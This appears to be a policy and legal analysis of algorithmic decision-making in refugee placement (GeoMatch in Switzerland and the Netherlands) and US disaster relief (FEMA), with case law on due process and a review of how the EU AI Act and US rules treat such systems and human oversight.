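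Family A has the better chance in the north but does not get the place, because the program compares what each family would lose by going elsewhere. A place therefore doesn't always go to the refugee with the higher chance there, although Utrecht University quotes Alajak as saying that it does. A related problem is that the program will tend to send refugees with poor prospects everywhere to the weaker region. Someone with a 6% chance in the north and a 3% chance in the south, for example, has only three percentage points to lose.

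Whether A has a complaint depends on what it could have expected otherwise. Nobody promised A a place in the north, and a random draw would have given it an average prospect of 45%. By that standard, the program lowered its prospect by 5 points, not 10. Bansak and colleagues argue that refugees who did not yet know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the algorithm, because it improves employment across the whole group. This is a good argument for adopting the system, but it is less comforting to A, which now knows that its own prospect is worse as a result.

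A's complaint is stronger if the prediction is unreliable. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes (2024)* points out that maximising predicted employment need not maximise actual employment, and could leave a group of refugees worse off than the existing policy would. The complaint is also stronger if the same kinds of people keep losing out. In a simulation of German placements, Kappenberger and colleagues found that algorithmic matching improved employment and social contact on average, but the gains varied by region and refugee group.

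If B has not arrived when the officer places A, the program is reserving the northern place for a simulated family. If no similar family arrives, A has lost its better region for very little benefit.

A useful explanation to A would include both predictions, the fact that the program maximises total employment rather than A's own, and what would have changed the result. Here, A would have gone north if its chance of employment in the south had been below 25%, because going south would then have reduced its chance more than B's. The agency could tell A this without identifying B.

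### Simulations and the Swiss trial

The first evidence for GeoMatch came from simulations that its developers published in 2018. They used US and Swiss records of past refugees to work out where the algorithm would have sent them, then used their own models to predict how many would have found work. Employment rose from about 34% to 47% in the US simulation and from 15% to 26% in the Swiss one. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* puts the relative gains at roughly 40–70%.

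The weakness of this method is that it uses the same model to choose placements and to evaluate them. Suppose a refugee really has a 20% chance of work in every city, but the model's estimates vary at random between 15% and 25%. The optimiser will pick a city with an estimate near 25% and report a gain of 5 points that does not exist. This error is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested the 2018 method on an artificial version of the US problem in which no assignment could beat a random one. The method still reported gains of about 60%.

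The developers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). One of their checks uses only refugees whom officials had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and counts their actual outcomes. On the 2018 US data, the gain is 14 points, close to the original 13, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 29. On an updated US data set, the gain is 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 16. A method that combines actual outcomes with the model's predictions gives about 9 points on both data sets. The simulated gains were therefore probably not just an artefact, but they could not show how much a government would gain in practice.

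The Swiss trial is much better evidence. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave about 2,000 refugee cases either a GeoMatch recommendation or a canton drawn by lot. The two groups had separate but identical quotas, so any gain from GeoMatch had to come from matching people to places rather than from sending more people to the strongest cantons.

In the comparison group, adults worked in 22.3% of the months over three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. In the 36th month, 47.7% of comparison cases had an adult in work, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 points. Measured per person, the gain that month was 4.6 points, less than half of what the 2018 Swiss simulation had predicted. Even so, Bansak and colleagues estimated that GeoMatch cost 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and saved the government about 1,300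 francs after that cost.

The effect could not be distinguished from zero for refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021, but it was 3.9 points for those who arrived in 2022 and 2023. The likely explanation is that the pandemic changed the labour market and made the older records less reliable for prediction, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. A government that adopts the tool should expect a similar problem in the next recession and check whether the predictions still hold.

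The result may not hold in the Netherlands. The Swiss trial compared GeoMatch with a random draw, whereas COA, the Dutch reception agency, was already trying to match people to places. The Global Compact on Refugees' *Screening and matching for Residence Permit holders* describes staff matching refugees to local and regional jobs before the algorithm was in use. The better those matches were, the less GeoMatch can improve on them.

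COA aims to raise employment by four percentage points within the first year with GeoMatch, which would be about a third above the starting level. Neither COA nor the developers appear to have published employment results from the Dutch trial.

### The Dutch dispute

COA describes its safeguards in *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. According to COA, GeoMatch recommends a placement, and an employee decides after considering where the refugee has friends or relatives and where they would like to live. If the employee doesn't follow the recommendation, COA records the reason. COA says it checks every month how often staff follow the recommendations and whether there are unintended effects such as discrimination, and that it uses data on ethnicity and religion only for those checks.

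The critics, Alajak and colleagues, worked with journalists from Follow the Money to obtain 35 documents through freedom of information requests. In the developers' technical file, they found charts ranking facts by their influence on each regional model. Age, country of origin, language and marital status ranked high, while past work in fields such as IT or logistics ranked low, even in regions known for those industries. They conclude that GeoMatch does not really match skills to jobs and carries a disproportionate risk of discrimination.

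The charts alone don't prove this. Suppose that being over 50 lowers family A's chance by ten points in both regions, to 40% in the north and 30% in the south. Age strongly affects the prediction, but the program's recommendation stays the same because A would still lose ten points by going south. A fact such as age changes where people go only if its effect differs between regions. The paper also cites the lack of a "female" variable alongside the "male" one as a sign of gender bias, but a single yes-or-no variable covers both sexes.

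According to a footnote in the same file, the developers projected that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year, or €4.5 million if it left out sensitive facts such as religion and ethnicity. The difference suggests that these facts affected placements. COA's register entry implies that COA left them out. But country of origin and mother tongue are still inputs, and a 2024 assessment by the consultancy Berenschot warned that such facts can stand in for ethnicity or religion.

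Other criticisms concern how the program measures success. According to the technical file, a refugee who works for a single day in the first year counts as employed, although COA's register entry lists taxable income as a second target. The developers also excluded refugees who had moved to a second region, because they could not tell which region had produced the result. About a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands move, so the data leave out many placements that went badly.

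The role of COA's staff is the weakest part of its case. COA agreed with the developers not to show staff the charts, on the ground that individual predictions would give an incomplete picture of COA's aims. An employee who cannot see why the program suggested Twente cannot explain the suggestion to a refugee or notice that it rests on a mistake. The logging rule may make this worse, because employees have to give a reason only when they reject the advice. Accepting it is therefore less work and leaves no reasons for a court to examine.

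Stanford's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* sets out the developers' general defence. They stress that officers can override any recommendation, and that the lab trains them in what the tool can and cannot take into account. The team completed several audits before the Dutch pilot, and it reviews outcomes across groups and can adjust the algorithm if one group is losing out. These are real safeguards, but the account does not mention the Utrecht study or explain why staff should not see what drove a recommendation. COA's monitoring could settle part of the argument, but in response to the information requests COA released its April 2025 monitoring report and withheld those from January, February and March.

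### Matching by preference

Another approach is to ask refugees where they want to live. Re:Match, a pilot that brought Ukrainian refugees from Poland to German towns, used an algorithm to compare what the refugees needed and wanted with what each town could offer. Refugees know things that official records do not contain, such as a cousin with a spare room or a fear of living near a particular community. The regular Swiss procedure does not consider preferences, apart from narrow exceptions for close family ties, health needs and unaccompanied children.

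The simplest method is to put families in a random order and let each choose from the places left. Nobody gains by lying about their wishes, since each family gets its favourite remaining place. However, refugees may know little about the regions on offer and choose a famous city with few jobs for them. Families late in the order also have much less choice.

Avidit Acharya and two of GeoMatch's developers, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller, have proposed a compromise in which the government sets a minimum for average predicted employment and families then choose in turn, as long as the minimum can still be met. Suppose family A wants the north, and family B wants the south because its relatives live there. If both get their wish, average predicted employment is 35%, which meets a minimum of 35%. A minimum of 40% would instead send both families to the region they did not want, for an average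 of 42.5%. Granting their wishes therefore lowers average predicted employment by 7.5 points, and the government must decide whether that is too much.

### When advice becomes a decision

Courts can review decisions, but advice on its own usually does not count as a decision. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, people normally cannot challenge a preparatory step separately from the decision it leads to. A refugee would therefore have to challenge the placement decision, and could argue that it is unlawful because the advice was flawed and nobody checked it.

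EU data protection law can treat advice as a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned credit, and no court appears to have extended the ruling to refugee placement.

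A refugee who made that argument would need to show how much weight officials give to the suggestions. The obvious evidence would be COA's monthly figures on how often staff follow the suggestions. A high figure would support the argument but not prove it, because Swiss officers accepted random draws as readily as GeoMatch's recommendations. Dutch staff also have more discretion, since they can add regions of their own. Refugees in Switzerland could not use the argument, because the country is outside the EU and its rule covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing.

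If Article 22 applies, the refugee is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, another dispute about credit scoring, the EU Court of Justice held that people must receive an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. A's 25% figure is an explanation of this kind.

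If officials really make the decision, a refugee can still rely on ordinary administrative law. In the 2017 AERIUS case, which concerned software that calculated nitrogen pollution, the Dutch Council of State held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation so that people could challenge them. AERIUS involved no machine learning, so applying the ruling to GeoMatch would extend it, but only modestly, because a refugee is no better placed than a farmer's neighbour to work out what a program has assumed. COA currently tells refugees on its website that a computer system estimates their chances of work in different regions, but Alajak and colleagues found no clear instructions for staff on how to explain this.

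### What a refugee can appeal

Even a refugee who is given a good explanation of the decision may have few grounds for appeal. The Swiss Asylum Act allows asylum seekers to contest the canton they are assigned to only on the ground that the allocation violates family unity. A family could appeal if the authority separated a mother from her young children, but not because its chance of finding work was ten points lower than in another canton. The refugees in the trial did not know that an algorithm might be involved, and Stanford's ethics board waived the requirement for their consent because the trial was part of routine placement.

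In the Netherlands, COA offers refugees a home in the chosen municipality. A refugee who refuses it can lose their place in the reception centre, and can usually challenge the placement only by appealing against that loss and arguing that the home was unsuitable. Most refugees will accept the home rather than take that risk, so the courts may rarely review the placements that refugees most object to.

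EU law offers another argument where the state also restricts people from moving after they are placed, as Germany does. In Alo and Osso (2016), which did not involve software, the EU Court of Justice held that a state may not tie people with subsidiary protection, a status close to that of a refugee, to one place merely to spread welfare costs. It may do so if they face greater difficulties with integration than other non-EU residents. A government using a tool like GeoMatch could argue that it places people to help them integrate, which is a better defence than a quota alone. But family A could answer that the tool had lowered its chance of finding work.

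To claim discrimination, A would need to show that the system treated it worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin or sex, but not that it lost its best region. A family cannot show such treatment from its own file, because the evidence is in the pattern across thousands of placements. A complaint to the data protection authority may be the most practical first step, since it is free, does not put A's housing at risk, and can lead the regulator to demand the monitoring data that COA has withheld.

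## How relief is granted or refused by computer

Disaster relief relies less on machine-learning models than refugee placement does. The models mostly estimate damage, while older software checks records and applies fixed rules. A disaster survivor whom a computer refuses may get nothing, whereas a refugee whom an algorithm places badly still gets somewhere to live.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives survivors of US disasters money for rent, repairs and other urgent needs. *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, an April 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles fires and the July 2025 Texas floods. FEMA received nearly 2.9 million applications after those disasters. By the end of September 2025, it had paid $3.2 billion to about 1.2 million individuals and households.

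### Estimating the damage

Damage models compare images of the same buildings from before and after a disaster. *Using Algorithms to Deliver Disaster Aid*, in Communications of the ACM, explains how Google's tool, Skai, does this. People first label hundreds of buildings in the disaster area by hand, and the model learns from those labels to estimate the damage to the other buildings. Google says Skai was 80% more accurate than manual assessment after the 2020 Beirut port explosion and a cyclone in Fiji. The figure is hard to interpret. If manual assessors had classified 60% of buildings correctly, an 80% improvement would take Skai to 108%, so Google may mean a reduction in errors.

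Computer models can speed up damage assessment. Specialists who analyse images or survey streets need several days to do this work, according to Manzini and Gottron, writing for Carnegie Mellon University. FEMA is developing models and remote sensing to map the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours. But an aerial image that shows a missing roof may not show that walls are soaked once the water has drained away, so FEMA still sends inspectors to homes. In GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response*, the agency says that its image-based assessments inform those inspections and "may even impact financial grants decisions".

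Simple methods can also change what people receive. In April 2020 FEMA's inspectors stopped listing each damaged item and began estimating a home's overall damage from a few indicators, such as floodwater height. GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2022) found that average awards were 35% lower under the new method. The old method may have been too generous, but FEMA had not checked whether the new one was accurate. In December 2025 it still had not done so and said it was waiting for a review council's report.

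FEMA experimented with asking applicants to rate their own damage. From March 2020, people who chose "minor" got no inspection unless they took further steps to request one, and without an inspection they could not get some kinds of relief. Applicants who did not know to ask could therefore lose that relief because of one answer on a form. Of the applicants who reported minor damage between January 2018 and November 2021, 43% turned out to have damage that qualified. FEMA later stopped the practice but kept the option of resuming it.

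### Records, rules and fraud flags

FEMA's software also searches public records to check who applicants are and whether they owned or lived in the damaged home. An honest applicant can fail this check. Suppose Rosa lives in a house that her grandmother left her, but nobody updated the land register. The software finds a different owner, so FEMA asks Rosa for proof, but the flood destroyed her documents. Since 2021 FEMA has accepted a signed statement as a last resort in some such cases.

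The next step is to apply the eligibility rules. For example, applicants with insurance must claim on it first, and those who own a suitable second home nearby cannot get housing assistance. GAO reported that FEMA found almost 2 million of the 4.4 million people referred to its main relief programme in 2016–2018 eligible and about 1.7 million ineligible. The most common reasons for ineligibility were insufficient damage, failure to submit evidence and failure to make contact with the inspector, and a family could be refused for either of the last two even if it needed help.

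Software can also refuse people in great need by applying a rule perfectly, and an accuracy test would count those refusals as correct. For example, people who were homeless before a disaster cannot get most of this assistance, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition.

Some applications then go to a fraud review queue, where staff can lock them, ask for documents or let them continue. Because fraud is usually rare, most flags can be wrong even when the detector is good. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90 of them and flags 3% of the honest applicants will also flag 297 honest people, about three in four of everyone flagged. A flag that prompts a quick check may delay their relief by a few days. One that leads straight to an accusation can do far more harm, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts, and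 Michigan's MiDAS system, which made fraud findings against nearly 40,000 people. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93% of the MiDAS findings were wrong.

### What the official inventories show

The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, publishes an inventory of its AI. According to Potomac Officers Club's *New Artificial Intelligence Technologies Join DHS Use Case Inventory*, the entry for FEMA's damage assessments confirms that they use machine learning. FEMA also plans a virtual assistant to guide people through applications, but in September 2025 it was still working out how to buy one.

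The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory labels a system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the staff who operate them and provide a way to appeal. The department has more than 50 of these systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The article covers a July 2026 update that mostly changed entries for immigration and airport screening. The department also downgraded some systems, one of them without explanation.

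A model that FEMA uses only to decide which streets to inspect first would probably not be labeled high-impact. It should be if its damage map determined whether a family got a grant. But federal guidance does not treat software that follows only human-written rules as AI, so a program that refuses thousands of people for missing documents need not appear in the AI inventory.

### Paying people who have not applied

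GiveDirectly used Skai differently after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Angueira (2024) describes the steps in *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene*. Skai identified the worst-hit areas, and a second Google tool combined the results with poverty data. GiveDirectly sent the chosen areas to Propel, an app for managing food benefits, which invited its users there to enrol. Nearly 1,000 households in North Carolina and Florida were due to receive $1,000 each on their benefit cards within days of the invitation. They didn't have to prove the damage, because the charity had already decided that people in those areas were eligible.

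The method misses many people. Propel serves about 5 million of the 22 million households that receive federal food benefits, and some poor families, including undocumented ones, don't receive those benefits. Parts of North Carolina still had no electricity for charging phones. After Hurricane Fiona struck Puerto Rico in 2022, GiveDirectly notified 700 people, but fewer than 200 accepted, probably because many suspected a scam.

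A household outside the chosen area never applies, so it receives no refusal and has nothing to appeal. A charity with limited money may reasonably accept that, but a government has to explain why one street got money and the next did not. Chris Smith, who used to run FEMA's individual assistance programme, told Angueira that public programmes lack a charity's freedom to experiment. FEMA paid smaller emergency grants to more than 693,000 households after the same two hurricanes, but each household had to apply.

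The best figures on accuracy come from Togo, whose government used phone records to choose poor people for payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. The model missed 53% of eligible households in a rural evaluation, according to Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*. Choosing people by district would have missed 55–67%. A scoring method based on household characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have. The programme targeted poverty, so these figures do not show how well phone data would identify people whose homes a storm had damaged.

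### Payments triggered by a forecast

Some relief schemes pay before a disaster strikes. The organisers agree in advance on a forecast, a threshold, a list of households and a sum, and release the money when the forecast passes the threshold. In July 2020 the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used such a scheme to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh shortly before floods peaked. Families can use the money to buy food or move livestock while the roads are still open.

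The cost-loss rule for evacuations can also set the threshold for sending relief before a flood. If $50 sent early saves a family $200 of losses in a flood, the scheme should pay once the chance of a flood exceeds 25%. In practice the threshold can be lower, because a poor family still has the $50 after a false alarm. However, families in the next flood lose out if the fund is empty by then.

Missed alarms are a more serious problem. If the river stays below the threshold but a levee breaks, families can lose their homes and get nothing, even though the software worked as designed. A second payment based on observed flooding would reach some of them. Families could also challenge the threshold or the list of households, but only if the organisers publish them.

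### When a system is 93% accurate

Suppose 10,000 people apply for relief and 4,000 are entitled to it. A computer system approves 90% of the entitled, so it pays 3,600 of them and wrongly refuses 400. It refuses 95% of the other 6,000 and wrongly pays 300. Overall, it decides 93% of cases correctly.

If 20% of the 400 people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, 64 get relief and 336 do not. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

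| | Wrongly refused | Put right on appeal | Still without relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% appeal | 400 | 64 | 336 |
| 3% appeal | 400 | about 10 | about 390 |
| 60% appeal | 400 | 192 | 208 |
| 20% appeal, and the system finds 92% of the entitled | 320 | about 51 | about 269 |

The 3% appeal rate is realistic, as The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that only 3% of applicants contest FEMA's rejections. Raising the appeal rate from 20% to 60% helps more people than a two-point improvement in how well the system identifies those entitled to relief. Halving the wrong refusals would help even more, leaving 168 people without relief, but the agency first has to find out which refusals are wrong.

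Appeals are one way to estimate how many refusals were wrong, but they are misleading when few people appeal. If 6.6% of an agency's 6,100 refusals were wrong but only 64 were overturned on appeal, counting successful appeals would put the error rate at about 1%. Checking a random sample of refusals would give a better estimate.

Vague letters also waste staff time. If 20% of the 5,700 people whom the system rightly refused also appeal, staff will read 1,140 unfounded appeals alongside the 80 valid ones. Some of those 1,140 people would not have appealed if the letter had explained, for example, that their insurance already covered the damage. The system's average accuracy doesn't help Rosa, who needs to know that it found her grandmother's name on the land register and which document would correct the mistake.

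### ACORN v. FEMA

The main American case on this problem followed Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. FEMA at first paid evacuees' rent under a short-term programme, then in early 2006 began moving them to a longer one, for which they had to apply. Thousands received computer-generated refusals whose only individual explanation was a code or short phrase. One man's first letter gave the result as "Ineligible-Other". His second recorded no change on appeal, and two more said he was eligible for a grant of $0. FEMA's guide to the codes referred people marked "Other" back to the reason on their letter. Evacuees who phoned the helpline could get a different explanation each time.

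FEMA planned to stop the short-term payments to most of these people on 31 August 2006. ACORN, a community organisation, sued that day on behalf of several thousand evacuees. In *Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, Judge Leon (2006) declined to block the cut-off immediately, and FEMA stopped the payments despite his warning that he might order back payments.

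FEMA first argued that federal law shields its discretionary decisions from review. Judge Leon rejected this because the evacuees were challenging FEMA's explanations, not its eligibility decisions, and an agency has no discretion to breach the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. A benefit counts as property if the claimant has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. Leon found such a claim because FEMA admitted that it had no discretion over who was eligible.

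Leon then applied the three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case on disability benefits. A court weighs the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the cost of those procedures to the government. The evacuees stood to lose their housing. The risk of error was high, since FEMA admitted that it had wrongly refused thousands of people, whom it reinstated weeks later. The right to appeal did not solve this, because people who did not know why FEMA had refused them could only guess what evidence to send. Explaining refusals more fully would cost little, partly because FEMA's computer system could easily add more information to the letters.

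On 29 November 2006 Leon ordered FEMA to explain the factual and legal basis for each refusal and how to correct the problem or appeal. He also ordered FEMA to restore the short-term payments and pay three months of arrears. In December an appeals court suspended the orders to pay but left the duty to explain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disaster Housing Assistance* (2007).

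The explanations made a large difference. By the end of January 2007, at least 1,063 of about 5,000 households had obtained benefits that FEMA had wrongly denied them, according to Public Citizen's *ACORN v. FEMA*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. That is about 21% of the refusals, roughly three times the rate in the example above. The plaintiffs then dropped the case. Leon had ruled only that they were highly likely to win, so his decision is a weaker precedent than a final judgment.

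A second case cast doubt on part of Leon's reasoning. In *Ridgely v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi set aside a similar order about renewals of rent assistance, in an opinion by King (2008). The statute and regulations said that FEMA "may" help people who qualified, but this wording did not by itself give anyone a right to the money. King still urged FEMA to give clearer reasons, but doubted that courts could order payments to people who had not yet shown they were eligible.

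In *Ridgely*, King left open whether FEMA's own practice had created a right to assistance. A FEMA official had testified in an earlier lawsuit that the first eligibility decision was "essentially automated" and that FEMA could not refuse someone who met the criteria. If that was also true of renewals, applicants might have a property right. A program that pays everyone who meets fixed rules could therefore strengthen their case. A model that ranks applicants by need and pays until the money runs out would make it harder to claim a right to payment, and therefore a right to reasons for a refusal. This argument extends *Ridgely*, which did not involve such a model.

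Ho and colleagues also extend the *Mathews* test, arguing that courts cannot weigh the risk of error unless agencies measure it, so adopting AI without testing it probably violates due process. They don't assume that staff do better than AI. In 2023, nearly half of US food-benefit denials were improper or lacked adequate notice.

FEMA's letters have also caused problems since *ACORN*. In 2020 GAO reported that some survivors thought they had been finally refused when FEMA was only asking for documents. FEMA rewrote the letters, then rewrote them again in 2024. Letters to survivors of Helene and Milton who had to send insurance documents began with "assistance not approved" in bold, followed by "not currently approved" and then "no decision". Many survivors could not get through by phone to ask what this meant. In the two weeks after Milton, up to 77% of daily calls to the helpline went unanswered.

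FEMA began sending clearer letters in January 2025 and added an online application tracker that June. The FEMA Act of 2025 would go further and give survivors their inspection files and a clear explanation of any refusal, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. It was still a bill in January 2026, when Lee (2026) analysed it for Congress.

### A queue instead of a refusal

Some developers of humanitarian software want to prevent automated refusals altogether. Nowak's rule is that a system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The argument for the rule is that a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, whereas a wrong payment usually loses only money. AllotNet, the ranking model that Nowak built around this rule, has so far been trained only on synthetic data.

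In the example, the system would pay 3,900 people immediately, including 300 by mistake, and send the other 6,100 to staff. If each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 3,050 hours. Twenty caseworkers, each reviewing for seven hours a day, would need about 22 working days, so the last applicant would wait more than four weeks. If the reviewers found 80% of the 400 entitled people, 320 would get relief, compared with 64 under the appeal system. Finding each person would take about nine and a half hours of staff time.

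About 700,000 applications after Hurricane Helene had led to no payment by September 2025. By the same calculation, reviewing each for half an hour would take 1,000 caseworkers about ten weeks. This is an upper estimate, because some applicants will have withdrawn, but agencies rarely have 1,000 caseworkers to spare. Ho and colleagues report that during the pandemic one state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff to handle unemployment claims, but increased its staff by 42%.

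An agency could shorten the queue by letting software refuse applications on simple grounds, such as an address outside the disaster area, as long as the refusal letter gave the reason and a person could quickly correct a mistake. It could also first review the decisions most likely to be wrong. Speeding up every review instead would make automation bias more likely.

The rule is also weaker when money is limited. If a fund can pay 4,000 families and the software puts Rosa 9,000th in the queue, she will get nothing even though nobody has rejected her. Before the money runs out, she should still receive a letter that explains her position and how to challenge it.

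## Human oversight: what the rules require and what experiments show

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person finds the mistakes. Most rules on government AI assume that someone can, and require human oversight, meaning that a person has the power, time and information to understand, correct or stop a system. Experiments suggest that officials who approve a system's output on a screen often lack the power, time or information to do this.

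### Which operations the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Even dangerous software, if it is not part of a regulated product, counts as high-risk only when its intended use is on a fixed list, Annex III.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most complete guide to the list. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt both sets of guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The table applies the draft to the operations in the earlier sections.

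| Operation | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a family gets money for rent after a flood | Yes | The list covers eligibility for essential public assistance, including housing benefits |
| Ranking applicants when relief is limited | Yes | The ranking affects who gets help and when |
| Flagging applications for a fraud check | Yes | A flag can delay or block a payment, even if a person investigates |
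| Predicting where a fire or flood will spread | No | A forecast does not decide where to send emergency services |
| Deciding where to send rescue crews | Yes | The list covers the dispatch of emergency services |
| Recommending an evacuation order | Arguable | An order moves residents, not emergency crews |
| Choosing a region for a recognised refugee | Arguable | The list covers who gets asylum, not where they then live |

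A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human is involved. Under the draft, software that recommends whether to pay unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a case handler decides. A supplier can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but not for a system that profiles people by using their personal data to evaluate them or predict what they will do.

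The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and much relief software is of this kind. But the Commission would judge connected programs as a whole. In one of its examples, a statistical model works out how often travellers on each route overstay, and an ordinary rules program uses the results to flag individuals. The combined system is high-risk, though neither part is on its own. By the same reasoning, a damage model that feeds a fixed-rules program for refusing grants would be high-risk. A tool that chooses which streets receive automatic payments is harder to classify, because it assesses places rather than people, but residents of the other streets get nothing.

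Some evacuation software may fall under the Act's entry for dispatching emergency services. The Commission says that these services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so a program that decided which care home got the first ambulances would be covered. An order telling residents to leave does not send anyone to them, so a supplier could argue that software like Ladris's would fall outside the list if a European city bought it. The opposing argument is that an order also puts crews to work, because police close roads and drivers collect people without cars. The reason for listing dispatch software also fits evacuation orders, since Recital 58 refers to decisions "in very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

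The draft's two wildfire examples are hard to tell apart. A program that predicts a fire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though staff still make the decision. A program that interprets weather data before a probable emergency, to help position firefighters, is exempt because analysts and a commander confirm the result. The difference seems to be how directly the output leads to dispatch, and a city could easily move from the second use to the first during a bad week of fires. Lim describes disaster decision systems generally as high-risk under the Act, but the draft does not support this for forecasting.

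The Act's migration entry offers little basis for treating refugee placement software as high-risk. It covers software that helps decide whether someone qualifies for asylum, a visa or a residence permit, and a recognised refugee already has that status. The entry on public assistance is a stronger basis. The Commission counts housing support as an essential service and treats software that prioritises applicants for particular social housing units as high-risk, and GeoMatch helps decide which Dutch municipality will house a refugee. COA could argue that GeoMatch does not decide who is eligible, because every refugee in the process gets an offer. If a court disagreed, COA could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because GeoMatch predicts each person's chance of work from personal data.

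The European Commission must assess every year whether the list needs changing. It could settle both arguable cases by adding them to the list, if they meet the Act's conditions.

### Oversight, assessments and logs

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the setting, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output.

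The authority using the system must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 26. It must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it.

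The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for disaster cases. A family refused relief in October may still be appealing in April, and people with an ordinary civil claim in Germany usually have three years to sue. An authority that expects claims after a fatal flood would be wise to keep everything for longer. The logs also need to record what the official did. If they show that an officer confirmed a refusal in the same minute the program recommended it, that is good evidence that nobody reviewed the case.

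Before first using a listed system, a public authority must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the authority to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the authority will do if harm occurs. The authority then sends the results to the regulator. For a grant program, the useful part would be an estimate of how many entitled people the program will refuse. Article 27 does not specifically require this estimate, and the regulator does not have to approve the assessment.

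Article 46 of the Act makes an exception for emergencies. Civil protection authorities facing a specific and imminent threat to life can start using a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks, if they ask for permission during or soon after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. This would work for a program that directs rescue boats, but it is less clear what discarding the results would mean for families who had already received or lost relief because of them.

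None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

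Systems already in use have even longer to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these duties generally apply to them only if someone significantly changes their design after the start date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A ministry that installs a relief program in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for three years without carrying out the Act's impact assessment.

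### Rules in the United States, Canada and the Council of Europe

US federal agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the government's 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Besides the testing, training and appeals described earlier, the memorandum requires an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and suitable human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring a system into compliance or stop using it.

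An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing for a particular system if meeting them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. FEMA could try to rely on the second ground after a major hurricane. The memorandum does not bind the states and counties that issue most evacuation orders.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, so that judges have more to examine. If changing a model in effect amended a rule, the agency would have to follow the same legal process as for amending the rule openly. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly. This is not current law, but under the proposal Rosa, the applicant whose house was still in her grandmother's name, could ask when FEMA last measured its wrong refusals.

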